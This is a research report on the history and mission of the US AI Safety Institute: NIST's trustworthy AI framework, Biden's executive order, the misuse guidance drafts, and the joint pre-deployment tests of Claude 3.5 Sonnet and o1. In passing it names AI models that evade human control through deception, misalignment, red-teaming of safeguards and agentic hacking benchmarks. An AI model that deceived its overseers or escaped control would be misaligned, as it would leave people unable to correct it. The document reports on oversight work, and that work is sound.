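# Catastrophic Risk and Broad Trustworthy AI in the Mission of the US AI Safety Institute

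## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and which two agendas did it inherit?

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a US government office that tested the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and wrote guidance on making them safer. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The office still exists but has been renamed twice, first in June 2025.

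The institute inherited two agendas. NIST had spent several years on the broad aim of what it calls trustworthy AI, meaning systems that are accurate, safe, fair, explainable and protective of privacy. In 2023 the White House added a narrower aim, which was to find out whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyber attack, or could escape human control.

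### NIST and trustworthy AI

NIST is a measurement agency. Its scientists develop tests, reference data and technical standards, and its official mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. It has no power to license an AI model, forbid its release or fine its developer. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022; NIST Special Publication (SP) 1270) states in a footnote that its guidance is voluntary, sets no legal standard and lacks the force of law.

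The trustworthy AI programme began before the Biden administration. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, and NIST responded that August with a plan for technical standards to speed the development of "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. A year later, NIST held a workshop on bias in AI.

The programme's central text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published on 26 January 2023 as Tabassi's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems. In its third chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the agency lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

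- Valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it.
- Safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully.
- Accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results.
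- Explainable and interpretable: users can learn how the system works and what its output means.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects people's control over information about themselves. A system lacks this quality if, for example, it can work out from anonymous records who a particular patient is.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: it does not treat groups of people unjustly. A lender's software may fail here if its training data contained few members of one ethnic group and it therefore misjudges applicants from that group.

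NIST treats validity and reliability as the base on which the other qualities rest. It also warns that the qualities can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, a technique that protects privacy may make a system less accurate, which may in turn affect decisions about fairness. NIST gives no formula for settling such conflicts and leaves each organisation to judge them in its own setting. It does say that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention. Catastrophic risk therefore had a place in trustworthy AI from the start, as the gravest case under "safe". But the framework included no arrangement for an outside examiner to test another organisation's model before release.

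SP 1270 deals only with bias, but it covers more kinds than the word usually suggests. Schwartz and her co-authors sort bias into three categories. Statistical and computational bias arises when the data do not represent the population, so that the system errs in a consistent direction. Human bias enters when people fill gaps in their information with assumptions. NIST's news release on the publication gives the example of officials who let a person's neighbourhood influence whether they suspect that person of a crime. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary rules of institutions, which can favour some groups over others even when nobody intends it. All three categories concern error and unequal treatment, not political slant in a chatbot's answers, which the second Trump administration would call ideological bias.

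Schwartz and colleagues conclude from these categories that better data and algorithms will not remove bias, because much of it lies in how organisations choose, build and use a system. They recommend a "socio-technical" approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it. They acknowledge that methods for measuring such things are only emerging, that American courts and regulators have no uniform test for unlawful bias, and that nobody can reduce the risk of bias in an AI system to zero. This approach took NIST some way beyond laboratory work and left it open to criticism, since its authority rests on exact measurement, though the harms in question, in hiring, health care and criminal justice, were well documented.

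### Executive Order 14110 and frontier testing

The frontier agenda reached NIST through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered almost every part of the federal government, from visas to hospitals. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but by then it had shaped the institute's first year.

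Its key legal term is "dual-use foundation model". To count as one, a model must meet several conditions together. Its developers trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns from raw material without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It is applicable across a wide range of contexts. And it performs at a high level, or could with easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Biden's order gives three examples of such tasks:

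- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model with the dangerous ability met the definition even if its developer had added technical safeguards to try to stop users from accessing that ability.

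Because nobody can tell before training a model whether it will have dangerous abilities, Biden used computing power as a provisional trigger for the duty to report. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

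The table groups the order's main AI tasks for NIST and the rest of the Commerce Department by subject. Deadlines run from 30 October 2023 unless the last column gives another starting point.

| Subject | Task | Responsible body and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity | NIST, 270 days |
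| Catastrophic risk | Guidelines for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), especially for dual-use foundation models, and environments for testing | NIST, 270 days |
| Catastrophic risk | Compulsory company reports on training runs, protection of model weights and red-team results | Commerce, 90 days |
| Catastrophic risk | Proposed rules under which cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models with potential for cyber attacks | Commerce, 90 days |
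| Catastrophic risk | Work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | NIST, to begin within 180 days |
| Catastrophic risk | Consultation and report on models whose weights anyone can download | Commerce, 270 days |
| Synthetic content | Report on authenticating, labelling and detecting AI-made material, and on preventing sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults | Commerce, 240 days |
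| Synthetic content | Guidance on the tools and practices in that report | Commerce, 180 days after the report |
| Privacy | Guidelines for judging "differential privacy", which lets agencies share facts about a group while provably limiting what leaks about any one person | NIST, 365 days |
| General guidance | Companions to the AI Risk Management Framework and to NIST's secure software framework, for generative AI | NIST, 270 days |
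| General guidance | Tools to help agencies manage the risks of their own AI | NIST, 90 days after the White House budget office issues its rules |
| General guidance | A plan for international work on AI standards | Commerce, 270 days |
| General guidance | A handbook on AI in global development | State Department and the US aid agency, with NIST, 365 days |

The categories overlap somewhat. Red-teaming, as the order defines it, includes searching for discriminatory as well as dangerous outputs, and open model weights concern innovation as much as security. Still, security work makes up the largest share, and fairness has no row of its own. Biden devoted a section of the order to equity and civil rights, but he gave its tasks to the Attorney General and to departments such as Labor, Health and Human Services, and Housing and Urban Development. NIST's part was indirect. It had to help other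 agencies follow practices that included checking their systems for algorithmic discrimination.

NIST also had a smaller role in addressing catastrophic risk than its later reputation suggests. Under the order, it wrote guidelines for developers to test their own models. The Department of Energy was to build tools to evaluate nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the Secretary of Commerce had the power to demand reports. The order did not require NIST to examine frontier models itself, and it did not mention an AI safety institute.

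NIST's voluntary guidance could also become mandatory through other agencies. Biden directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure. He then directed officials to take steps towards making those guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory.

### The London announcement

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the US Embassy in London, on the eve of her appearance at the British government's AI safety summit. Her speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), began with the dangers that had prompted the summit: cyber attacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions. She said people often call these threats existential because they could endanger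 humanity's existence. She called them profound and said they required global action, then turned to harms already under way which, "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people affected, and whether AI-made disinformation was not existential for democracy.

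Harris wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. Her rhetorical use of "existential" for harms to individuals is easy to criticize, because an event that ruins one life differs in kind from one that kills everyone, and the word stops being useful if it covers both. But she did not claim that the harms were equal in size.

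That put her in the middle of an argument that had divided AI researchers for years. Some fear that future systems could kill very large numbers of people, through misuse or loss of control. Since no one could reverse such an event, they want tests and safeguards in place before the systems exist. Others, many of them from ethics and civil rights, focus on people whom automated systems already harm. They object that talk of extinction draws money and political attention away from those people and flatters companies by making their products sound all-powerful. The two sides disagree partly about how likely a catastrophe is and partly about whether attention to one problem must come at the expense of the other. An examiner with access to a model can test it both for racial bias and for whether it helps with bioweapons. But the two tests need different experts and yield different evidence, because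 a wrongful arrest leaves a record, while examiners have to infer the chance of a catastrophe from what a model can do under test.

The White House put the institute's first mandate in writing on the day of the speech, in a *FACT SHEET* (2023) archived by the American Presidency Project. The institute was to put NIST's risk framework into practice, write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating and reducing "dangerous capabilities", and carry out evaluations, including red-teaming. It would also prepare technical guidance for regulators to use in rulemaking and enforcement on labelling AI-made content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. The mandate's breadth came from the fact sheet, which added direct testing and discrimination to the tasks Biden had given NIST two days earlier. The Commerce Department's announcement covered the same two areas in milder terms. According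 to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, researchers would get environments in which to evaluate emerging risks and address "known impacts".

Accounts differ on when the institute began. Harris spoke on 1 November 2023 as if it already existed. Nextgov, in *NIST's new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach*, dates its establishment to February 2024, when Elizabeth Kelly became its director. In March Kelly named three pillars of its work: testing and evaluation, safety and security protocols, and guidance on AI-generated content. Discrimination was not among them. By June, after Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had published a strategic vision for the institute, Kelly was presenting a plan to test frontier models directly, with an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security. Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024) contains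 slides from both Kelly and NIST's chief AI adviser. A version of the risk framework for inclusive hiring appears in the adviser's part but not in Kelly's.

The institute has had three names:

- November 2023: US AI Safety Institute (AISI)
- June 2025: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- By October 2026: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)

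## What did the May 2024 strategic vision promise?

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, as an international AI summit began in Seoul. Biden's executive order had not mentioned the institute, so the strategic vision was the main public text against which supporters and critics could judge its work. It set out two principles, five challenges and three goals. It included both bioweapons and individual rights in the institute's mission but did not specify how much effort each deserved.

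### Safety, trust and innovation

The two principles are that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The strategic vision connects safety to the economy in one sentence: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." For example, a hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic system it fears will misread scans. If tests show the system is reliable, the hospital buys it, and the money and experience from such sales help developers build better systems.

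This reasoning suited NIST's mission of promoting innovation. It also gave Kelly, the institute's director, an answer to people who feared that safety work would slow the industry down. Gregory Allen raised that worry when he interviewed her on 31 July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. She replied that she did not see safety and innovation as at odds, according to the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Allen agreed and drew an analogy with electric cars, which far fewer people would buy if they had a 10 per cent chance of bursting into flames.

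The analogy fits faults that hurt the buyer better than it fits catastrophic risk. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers' emails loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to plan a biological attack, so the shop's business gives the developer little reason to prevent one. Kelly argued that developers have their own incentive, because a serious failure could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. That is true of the industry, but a single developer bears only part of the loss and saves the full cost of any test it skips. Kelly made better arguments for government testing when she told Allen that protecting national security and public safety is a core function of government, and that federal agencies have unusual expertise in cyber attacks and biological threats.

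People also sometimes adopt AI before it has earned their trust. ChatGPT reached the public a year before Vice President Harris announced the institute, and Kelly, in an August 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), called it the fastest-growing consumer product of all time. Some users trust AI too readily. *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), which the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) prepared for the White House in the same month as the vision, warns that people may miss a system's mistakes because they trust it too much. Good testing should make such people more cautious, which could reduce adoption.

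Much of the vision concerns measurement because of its principle that safety depends on science. The document lists five key challenges for the field, three of which appear in the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*: frontier AI lacks standard metrics, methods for testing and validating systems are underdeveloped, and there is too little coordination within the United States and between countries. At CSIS, Kelly described the scientific gaps behind these problems. Researchers could not fully explain why models produce some of their outputs, they did not know which safeguards worked best, and new abilities still surprised the models' own developers.

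The advisory committee, NAIAC, said that safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research, and that even red-teaming had no agreed best practice or standards for disclosing results. It called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative". Schwartz and colleagues had said much the same of methods for measuring bias. A commitment to science therefore favoured neither of the institute's agendas, since both lacked established measurements.

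### The three goals

The vision's three goals are to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread safety practices, and support institutions and coordination on AI safety.

To advance the science, the institute planned to conduct and coordinate technical research and to test advanced models for potential and emerging risks. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* mentions two of the methods: red-teaming, and A/B testing, which compares two versions of a system under the same conditions. The institute wanted to check before release that systems respected both rights and security. But the dangers listed under this goal are chemical, biological and cyber attacks and risks to human oversight, which closely follow the examples in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. For harms that already exist, the vision refers to work with "the NIST labs", the parent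 agency's own laboratories, which had built the trustworthy AI programme.

Allen asked Kelly why a testing body should do fundamental research at all. He would have expected the National Science Foundation to do the research and a body such as the federal road safety agency to do the testing. She answered that NIST had combined research with practical guidance for more than a century, and that AI changed too quickly for NIST to publish guidance and leave it alone, as it usually did. If the institute had to revise its advice every few months, its staff needed to know the latest research and contribute to it. The research she had in mind, as her June 2024 slides show, was work on interpretability, which means finding out how a model arrives at its outputs, and on new ways to reduce risk.

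The institute's goal for practices was to turn this research into guidelines for evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks. Kelly told Allen that companies, research institutes and non-profit groups were publishing different standards, and that the field needed a "gold standard". The guidelines would be voluntary, but Allen suggested they might still change behaviour, because a bank's technology chief could read them and ask a model's supplier to prove that it had taken the recommended steps. Kelly agreed and added that the federal government, as a potential buyer of AI systems, could ask the same questions. This seems plausible for large customers with technical staff, but less so for a small firm or a member of the public.

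Under the goal of supporting institutions, the institute hoped others would use its methods. It sought help from national laboratories and other federal agencies, and it already had the consortium, whose roughly 280 members included universities, civil-society bodies, AI developers and firms in health care and finance. Raimondo also announced a network of safety institutes and similar offices in other countries. Allen illustrated the benefit of shared measurement with a hypothetical safety score. Europe might require a score of ten and the United States only five, but if the two governments measured the score differently, American companies would need separate compliance teams and technical methods for each market. Kelly said this kind of alignment was one of the outcomes she wanted.

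Nextgov reports that the words "possible", "actionable" and "sustainable" were to guide the institute's work. They fit the three goals well, since research makes it possible to measure a risk, guidelines help developers act on the measurement, and institutions sustain the practice. Kelly described the process as a cycle in which research, testing and guidance inform one another. If a test shows that users can easily bypass a safeguard, for example, researchers can look for a better one and the institute can change its advice.

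Under this cycle, guidance and international agreements on a risk were supposed to draw on evidence from research and testing. If the institute's own examiners tested whether AI models could help someone make bioweapons while the NIST laboratories studied discrimination, guidance on discrimination would depend on results from outside the institute. This could work, since both groups belonged to the same agency, but it made the broad part of the mission depend on people whom Kelly did not direct.

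### Individual rights, public safety and national security

The vision repeatedly refers to individual rights, public safety and national security. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, uses all three phrases to describe an institute concerned with AI safety "across the spectrum of risks". CSIS repeated them when it advertised Kelly's July talk. In practice, the vision defines the institute's field by the range of risks it covers.

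The phrases join the two agendas that the institute inherited. Someone worried about cyber attacks could find that concern under national security, and someone worried about wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition could find it under individual rights. They didn't have to agree on which problem mattered more. Harris had tried to do the same in London by stretching "existential" to cover both kinds of harm. The vision's wording is calmer and easier to defend because it doesn't imply that the harms are alike.

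The strategic vision avoids the most contentious vocabulary on both sides of the debate. The words "bias", "discrimination", "misinformation" and "catastrophic" do not appear in it. "Fair" and "privacy-enhanced", two of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, occur only in a closing note about NIST.

The omissions affect discrimination more than catastrophic risk, however. The strategic vision uses neither term, but it names specific attacks and the threat to human oversight, while giving no concrete example of discrimination. The difference is clearest under the goal concerning practices, where the passage on guidance for reducing risks does not mention individual rights or promise companies advice on unfair treatment.

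NAIAC said much more plainly that AI safety includes "known harms to people such as bias and discrimination" as well as possible chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophes. It recommended that the institute treat safety as "an expansive field", and warned that focusing too much on any one kind of risk would give an incomplete picture of safe AI. The committee had members from the AI industry, including a co-founder of Anthropic and executives from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as academics and a trade union representative.

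The committee argued for breadth on the grounds that safety depends on where people use a model and how they respond to it, as well as on the model itself. By one count it cited, 86 per cent of existing evaluations of generative AI examined what systems could do, and not how people interacted with them or how they affected society. The committee therefore wanted the institute to study discrimination and companies' safety practices, and to use trials with human participants. It also wanted standards for both "relatively low-capability automated decision systems" and frontier models.

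That last recommendation points to a limit that is easy to miss because the vision lists such a broad range of risks. The testing it describes is of advanced models and systems, but much of the discrimination that worried civil rights groups came from older and simpler software. For example, a program that ranks applicants for a flat may treat people unfairly, yet an institute that took individual rights seriously and tested every new frontier model for bias might never examine it.

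People inside the institute could still read the mission broadly. In remarks published by Stanford, Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who became a senior adviser at the institute, gave three examples of questions that red-teaming should answer: whether someone could use a model to design a weapon of mass destruction, whether a model could break into a company's or government's computers, and whether it would amplify bias and discrimination. Reich put all three on one list, which the drafters had not done.

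The vision is cautiously worded. The institute "intends" to do some things and "may seek to" do others, and its projects "may contribute" to reports, guidance and eventually legislation. Some of this caution was realistic, because the institute needed developers' consent to examine an unreleased model and Congress had not yet established it in law. But the vision also did not rank the three kinds of risk or divide the budget among them, though the institute could have done both without anyone else's consent.

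The institute had too little money to pursue every risk in the vision with equal energy, so it needed to rank them. Kelly told TIME (*Elizabeth Kelly*, 2024) that senators from both parties had said to her, "we gave you 10 million, but it should have been 100 million". Allen estimated that the UK institute had about £50 million a year, or roughly $65 million. Kelly insisted, however, that she had the resources to meet her duties under the executive order.

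### How Kelly described her priorities

At CSIS in July, Kelly described the mission more narrowly than the vision had. She divided the executive order into three parts. The first was support for innovation, through research money and skilled workers. The second was the use of AI in ordinary decisions, such as lending and hiring, where existing regulators already had legal powers. The institute's concern was the third, "the underlying frontier models that are powering all this innovation".

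This division of work made administrative sense. A regulator that enforces lending law can demand records from a bank and punish it, whereas the institute could only offer advice. Few regulators had staff who could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, while Kelly's head of safety, Paul Christiano, had co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. But Kelly's division also moved the most familiar examples of algorithmic discrimination out of the institute's main work. She did not mention bias, discrimination or privacy at any point in the conversation.

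Kelly interpreted "frontier" flexibly, saying the institute would look at any model that showed a substantial increase in capabilities, even if it fell below the executive order's computing threshold. She gave Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o as examples of smaller models that had improved. Developers were learning to get more from less computing power, so a fixed threshold could miss a dangerous model. Allen asked whether the institute would keep monitoring current frontier models after they became routine, and Kelly answered that its focus would shift as the technology changed.

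July was one of four occasions between June and September 2024 on which Kelly publicly set out the institute's priorities. Her emphasis varied.

| Occasion | Security risks she named | Other harms she named |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June, her slides for NIST's advisory committee (with Tabassi's) | Capabilities that could threaten national security, as the "initial focus" of testing | Synthetic content |
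| 31 July, interview at a think tank (CSIS) | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Synthetic content |
| 12 August, public interview (Washington AI Network) | Cyber attacks, biological weapons | Privacy, bias, discrimination and synthetic content, including sexual images of children and of people who had not consented |
| 5 September, magazine interview (TIME) | Threats to national security and public safety | Privacy and synthetic content |

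Kelly's August answer is the strongest evidence for a broad reading of the mission. When an audience member asked about AI that might surpass human intelligence, she replied that the institute took "a broad view of safety". She said it was "very much focused on the here and now risks" while also "monitoring potential and emerging risks". Twelve days earlier, she had presented frontier AI as the institute's special concern. In August she also borrowed Harris's argument from London, describing present harms as "existential for people on a daily basis".

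Kelly may have adjusted her emphasis to suit her audience, or she may have answered different questions. Her plans are better evidence of her priorities than her choice of words. When Allen asked what to expect over the next 12 months, she listed tests of frontier models before release, final guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, guidance on synthetic content, and a meeting of the international network in San Francisco. None of these was specifically about bias or privacy. Synthetic content was the only existing harm that was clearly part of her plans, and the executive order had set deadlines for work on it.

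When Kelly was asked about human rights in August, she talked about the people who would take part in the institute's work. The consortium included civil-society groups and trade unions, her head of international engagement had spent his career on human rights, and she wanted developing countries to have a voice in the network. She had also hired ethicists and anthropologists. Such people might well notice harms that computer scientists would miss, but involving them was not the same as having a plan to test for those harms or a standard for judging them.

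All of this was compatible with the vision, which left Kelly to decide which risks to examine first, how to divide her staff and money, and how much "individual rights" should affect model testing. But the executive order set several deadlines, and in August she was still negotiating with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others for access to their models. She also had to think about the November election. Asked then how the work would survive a change of president, she said that "parts of AI safety" were truly bipartisan, and named public safety and national security.

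Funding also affected the choice. In the same interview, Kelly said that the President had asked Congress for far more money than the institute had received, and that with that amount it could address a broader range of harms.

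## What did the institute test and publish itself?

Between July 2024 and January 2025 the institute's staff wrote two drafts of guidance on the misuse of AI models and, with the UK institute, tested two models before their developers released them. The staff also began several smaller projects. Most of this work dealt with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and neither model test covered bias or privacy.

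The institute had $10 million for 2024, and President Biden asked Congress for about $48 million more for the institute and related AI work at NIST the following year. In April 2024 Raimondo announced five senior appointments, including Christiano and Reich, which brought the leadership to seven people. The institute relied partly on other agencies for expertise on weapons and hacking.

### The guidance on misuse

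The institute's main publication was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). NIST released it as a draft for public comment in July 2024, in response to the executive order's requirement for guidelines on testing such models. NIST attributed the draft to the institute and released it alongside finished documents on generative AI, secure software and international standards. Like NIST's other guidance, it was voluntary.

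The draft concerns people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, deception and obfuscation, and sexual images of children or of real adults who have not consented. The weapons and cyber attacks come from Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The sexual images differ from those threats in scale, and people were already making such images, so even this document went somewhat beyond catastrophic risk.

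The section on scope excludes "bias, discrimination, and hallucination" (a hallucination is a falsehood that a model makes up). The institute called these risks important but referred developers to NIST's risk framework, the framework's companion for generative AI, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles from 2022.

The draft gives developers seven objectives, roughly in the order in which they would build and release a model:

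1. Anticipate misuse: before building the model, the developer lists "threat profiles". Each names a malicious actor, the harmful task and the ability that would help with it. The developer then predicts the model's abilities from those of similar models and estimates how far it would improve on tools the actor already has.
2. Make a plan: for each threat, the developer decides what level of risk it would find unacceptable. It plans its security and safeguards accordingly, and decides what to do if they prove inadequate.
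3. Prevent theft: the developer considers both outside hackers and its own employees. If it cannot protect the model well enough, it changes or halts development until it can.
4. Measure the risk: the developer tests for dangerous abilities, using cheap tests where they can rule a danger out and more precise ones where they cannot. Independent red teams try to get past the safeguards.
5. Decide on release: the developer gives people access only if the remaining risk is within its limit, preferably with a margin of safety. It takes particular care before letting the public download the model's weights, because it can then no longer monitor or restrict how people use them.
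6. Watch for misuse: after release, the developer monitors use, prepares for emergencies and protects employees who report problems. It also promises not to sue outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.
7. Inform others: the developer publishes regular reports on its tests, safeguards and decisions.

Suppose a developer fears that a criminal gang will use its next model to break into hospital computers. The developer compares the model with the hacking tools the gang already has and decides how much extra risk to accept. It then tests how well the model finds software flaws and asks outsiders to try to defeat the safeguards. If the tests go badly, it can strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or cancel the release.

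The draft's weak point is that the developer alone decides how much risk to accept. A cautious company and a reckless one could both follow the draft and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The draft encourages developers to record their risk limits and reasons, and outsiders could at least criticise a company that published them.

US AISI also listed reasons developers would find the work hard. A model's performance on one task may be poor evidence of how it will perform on another, even a closely related one. An attacker may need equipment and materials that no chatbot can supply, so a high test score does not necessarily mean a high risk. Much expert knowledge of biological and chemical weapons is secret, so it is difficult for a company to test for these risks without help, which supports Kelly's case for government testing.

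### The January 2025 revision

The institute published the second draft of its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The new version kept seven objectives but renamed them, and it added three long appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. Sexual images remained among the draft's examples but did not get an appendix.

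The institute also gave more attention to companies other than the original developer. For example, a cloud provider could protect the model's weights, while an app store could set terms of service and report abuse. The institute adapted the advice for developers of open-weight models as well.

Throughout the revision, the institute emphasised "marginal risk", the additional risk that a model creates beyond what people can already do with other tools. If a search engine gives a criminal the same help, releasing the model changes little. The institute had already asked for such comparisons in its July draft, and they sensibly guard against blaming AI for dangers that exist without it. But they can mislead if a developer always compares its new model with the previous one, because many small increases in risk may add up to a large one.

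The revision was less demanding of developers in some respects. In July the institute had asked them to define an unacceptable level of risk for each threat, whereas in January it asked them to match safeguards to the abilities they expected a model to have and to consider their own tolerance for risk. The institute had also told developers in July to release a model only if they had the risk adequately under control, and had mentioned cancellation as an option. In January it asked them to consider modifying or delaying the release. In both versions, the institute accepted that a developer might have to halt its work until it could keep a dangerous model secure.

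The second draft drops the words "bias, discrimination, and hallucination" from its section on scope and states only that it does not cover every important risk. NIST does not include the deletion in its list of main changes. The deletion had little practical effect, because the institute still offered developers no practices for reducing discrimination. But it removed the clearest public statement of what the institute was leaving to others.

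The guidance also omitted part of catastrophic risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worries about AI escaping human control, welcomed the first draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but asked for later guidance on accidents and misalignment. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, which can happen without a malicious user. The second draft addresses deliberate misuse and states in a footnote that it does not cover accidental harm.

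### Agreements and a presidential memorandum

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose consent it needed to test their unreleased models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to them, working closely with the UK institute.

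Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. If a company refused access to its next model, the institute presumably could only complain. NIST promised evaluations across "a range of risk areas" without naming them, so the tests could cover bias as well as bioweapons.

Biden gave the institute more detailed instructions on 24 October in the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the National Security Memorandum. He made it the government's main point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), this role covered unclassified safety tests before release, including assessments of biosecurity risks. The memorandum also lists cybersecurity, chemical weapons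 and the autonomy of AI systems, and assigns nuclear risks to the Department of Energy.

The memorandum says that, beyond security, the voluntary tests should address risks to human rights and civil liberties "as appropriate", and it mentions privacy, discrimination and bias. This was a firmer basis for broad testing than the strategic vision had offered, though "as appropriate" let the institute postpone such tests.

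The tasks with deadlines were narrower. The government technology news site FedScoop reported that the institute had 180 days to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyber attacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Biden also included "other risks" that the institute might identify.

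The institute had the same 180 days to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. The second misuse draft quotes this instruction. One of the topics Biden set for the guidance again covers harm to individuals, here from people who misuse models to harass or impersonate somebody. Federal agencies that tested AI systems for safety also had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*.

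The memorandum defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments, CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes. Like Kelly's approach, this definition did not depend on a fixed amount of computing power.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK institutes first jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. They then jointly tested OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December. Both times, they gave the developer their findings before the release and told the public about four weeks after it for Sonnet and two weeks after it for o1.

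NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four areas of testing: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists the first three. NIST's reason for including AI development was that a model able to improve other software could make existing technologies more powerful. Biden's memorandum also treated the automated development of dangerous models as a possible security threat.

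The two institutes ran separate tests and compared each model with several already available. In many tests the model worked as an agent, meaning it could act using software tools as well as answer questions. As US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe in their technical report on Sonnet, the testers' software gave the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed an action, the software carried it out in an isolated computer environment, and the model saw the result before choosing the next step. This continued until the model finished the task or reached a limit.

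To test how well models could carry out cyber attacks, the US institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a simulated system. Human teams had solved some in under ten minutes and needed many hours for others. The models got ten attempts at each exercise, and the institute counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a reasonable measure of danger, since a real attacker can also try again.

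The UK institute used 47 exercises, 32 of which were private, so a model could not have seen their answers during training. Experts graded the exercises by the skill they required. An "apprentice" exercise, for example, required the skill of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

These are the main scores, with the best comparison model's score after each:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet / best comparison | o1 / best comparison |
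|---|---|---|
| US institute: public hacking exercises solved | 32.5% / 35% | 45% / 35% |
| UK institute: apprentice-level hacking exercises solved | 36% / 29% | 46% / 46% |
| US institute: average improvement of machine-learning models | 57% / 48% | 48% / 49% |
| UK institute: software engineering tasks solved | 66% / 64% | 50% / 67% |
| UK institute: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% / 35% | 57% / 58% |

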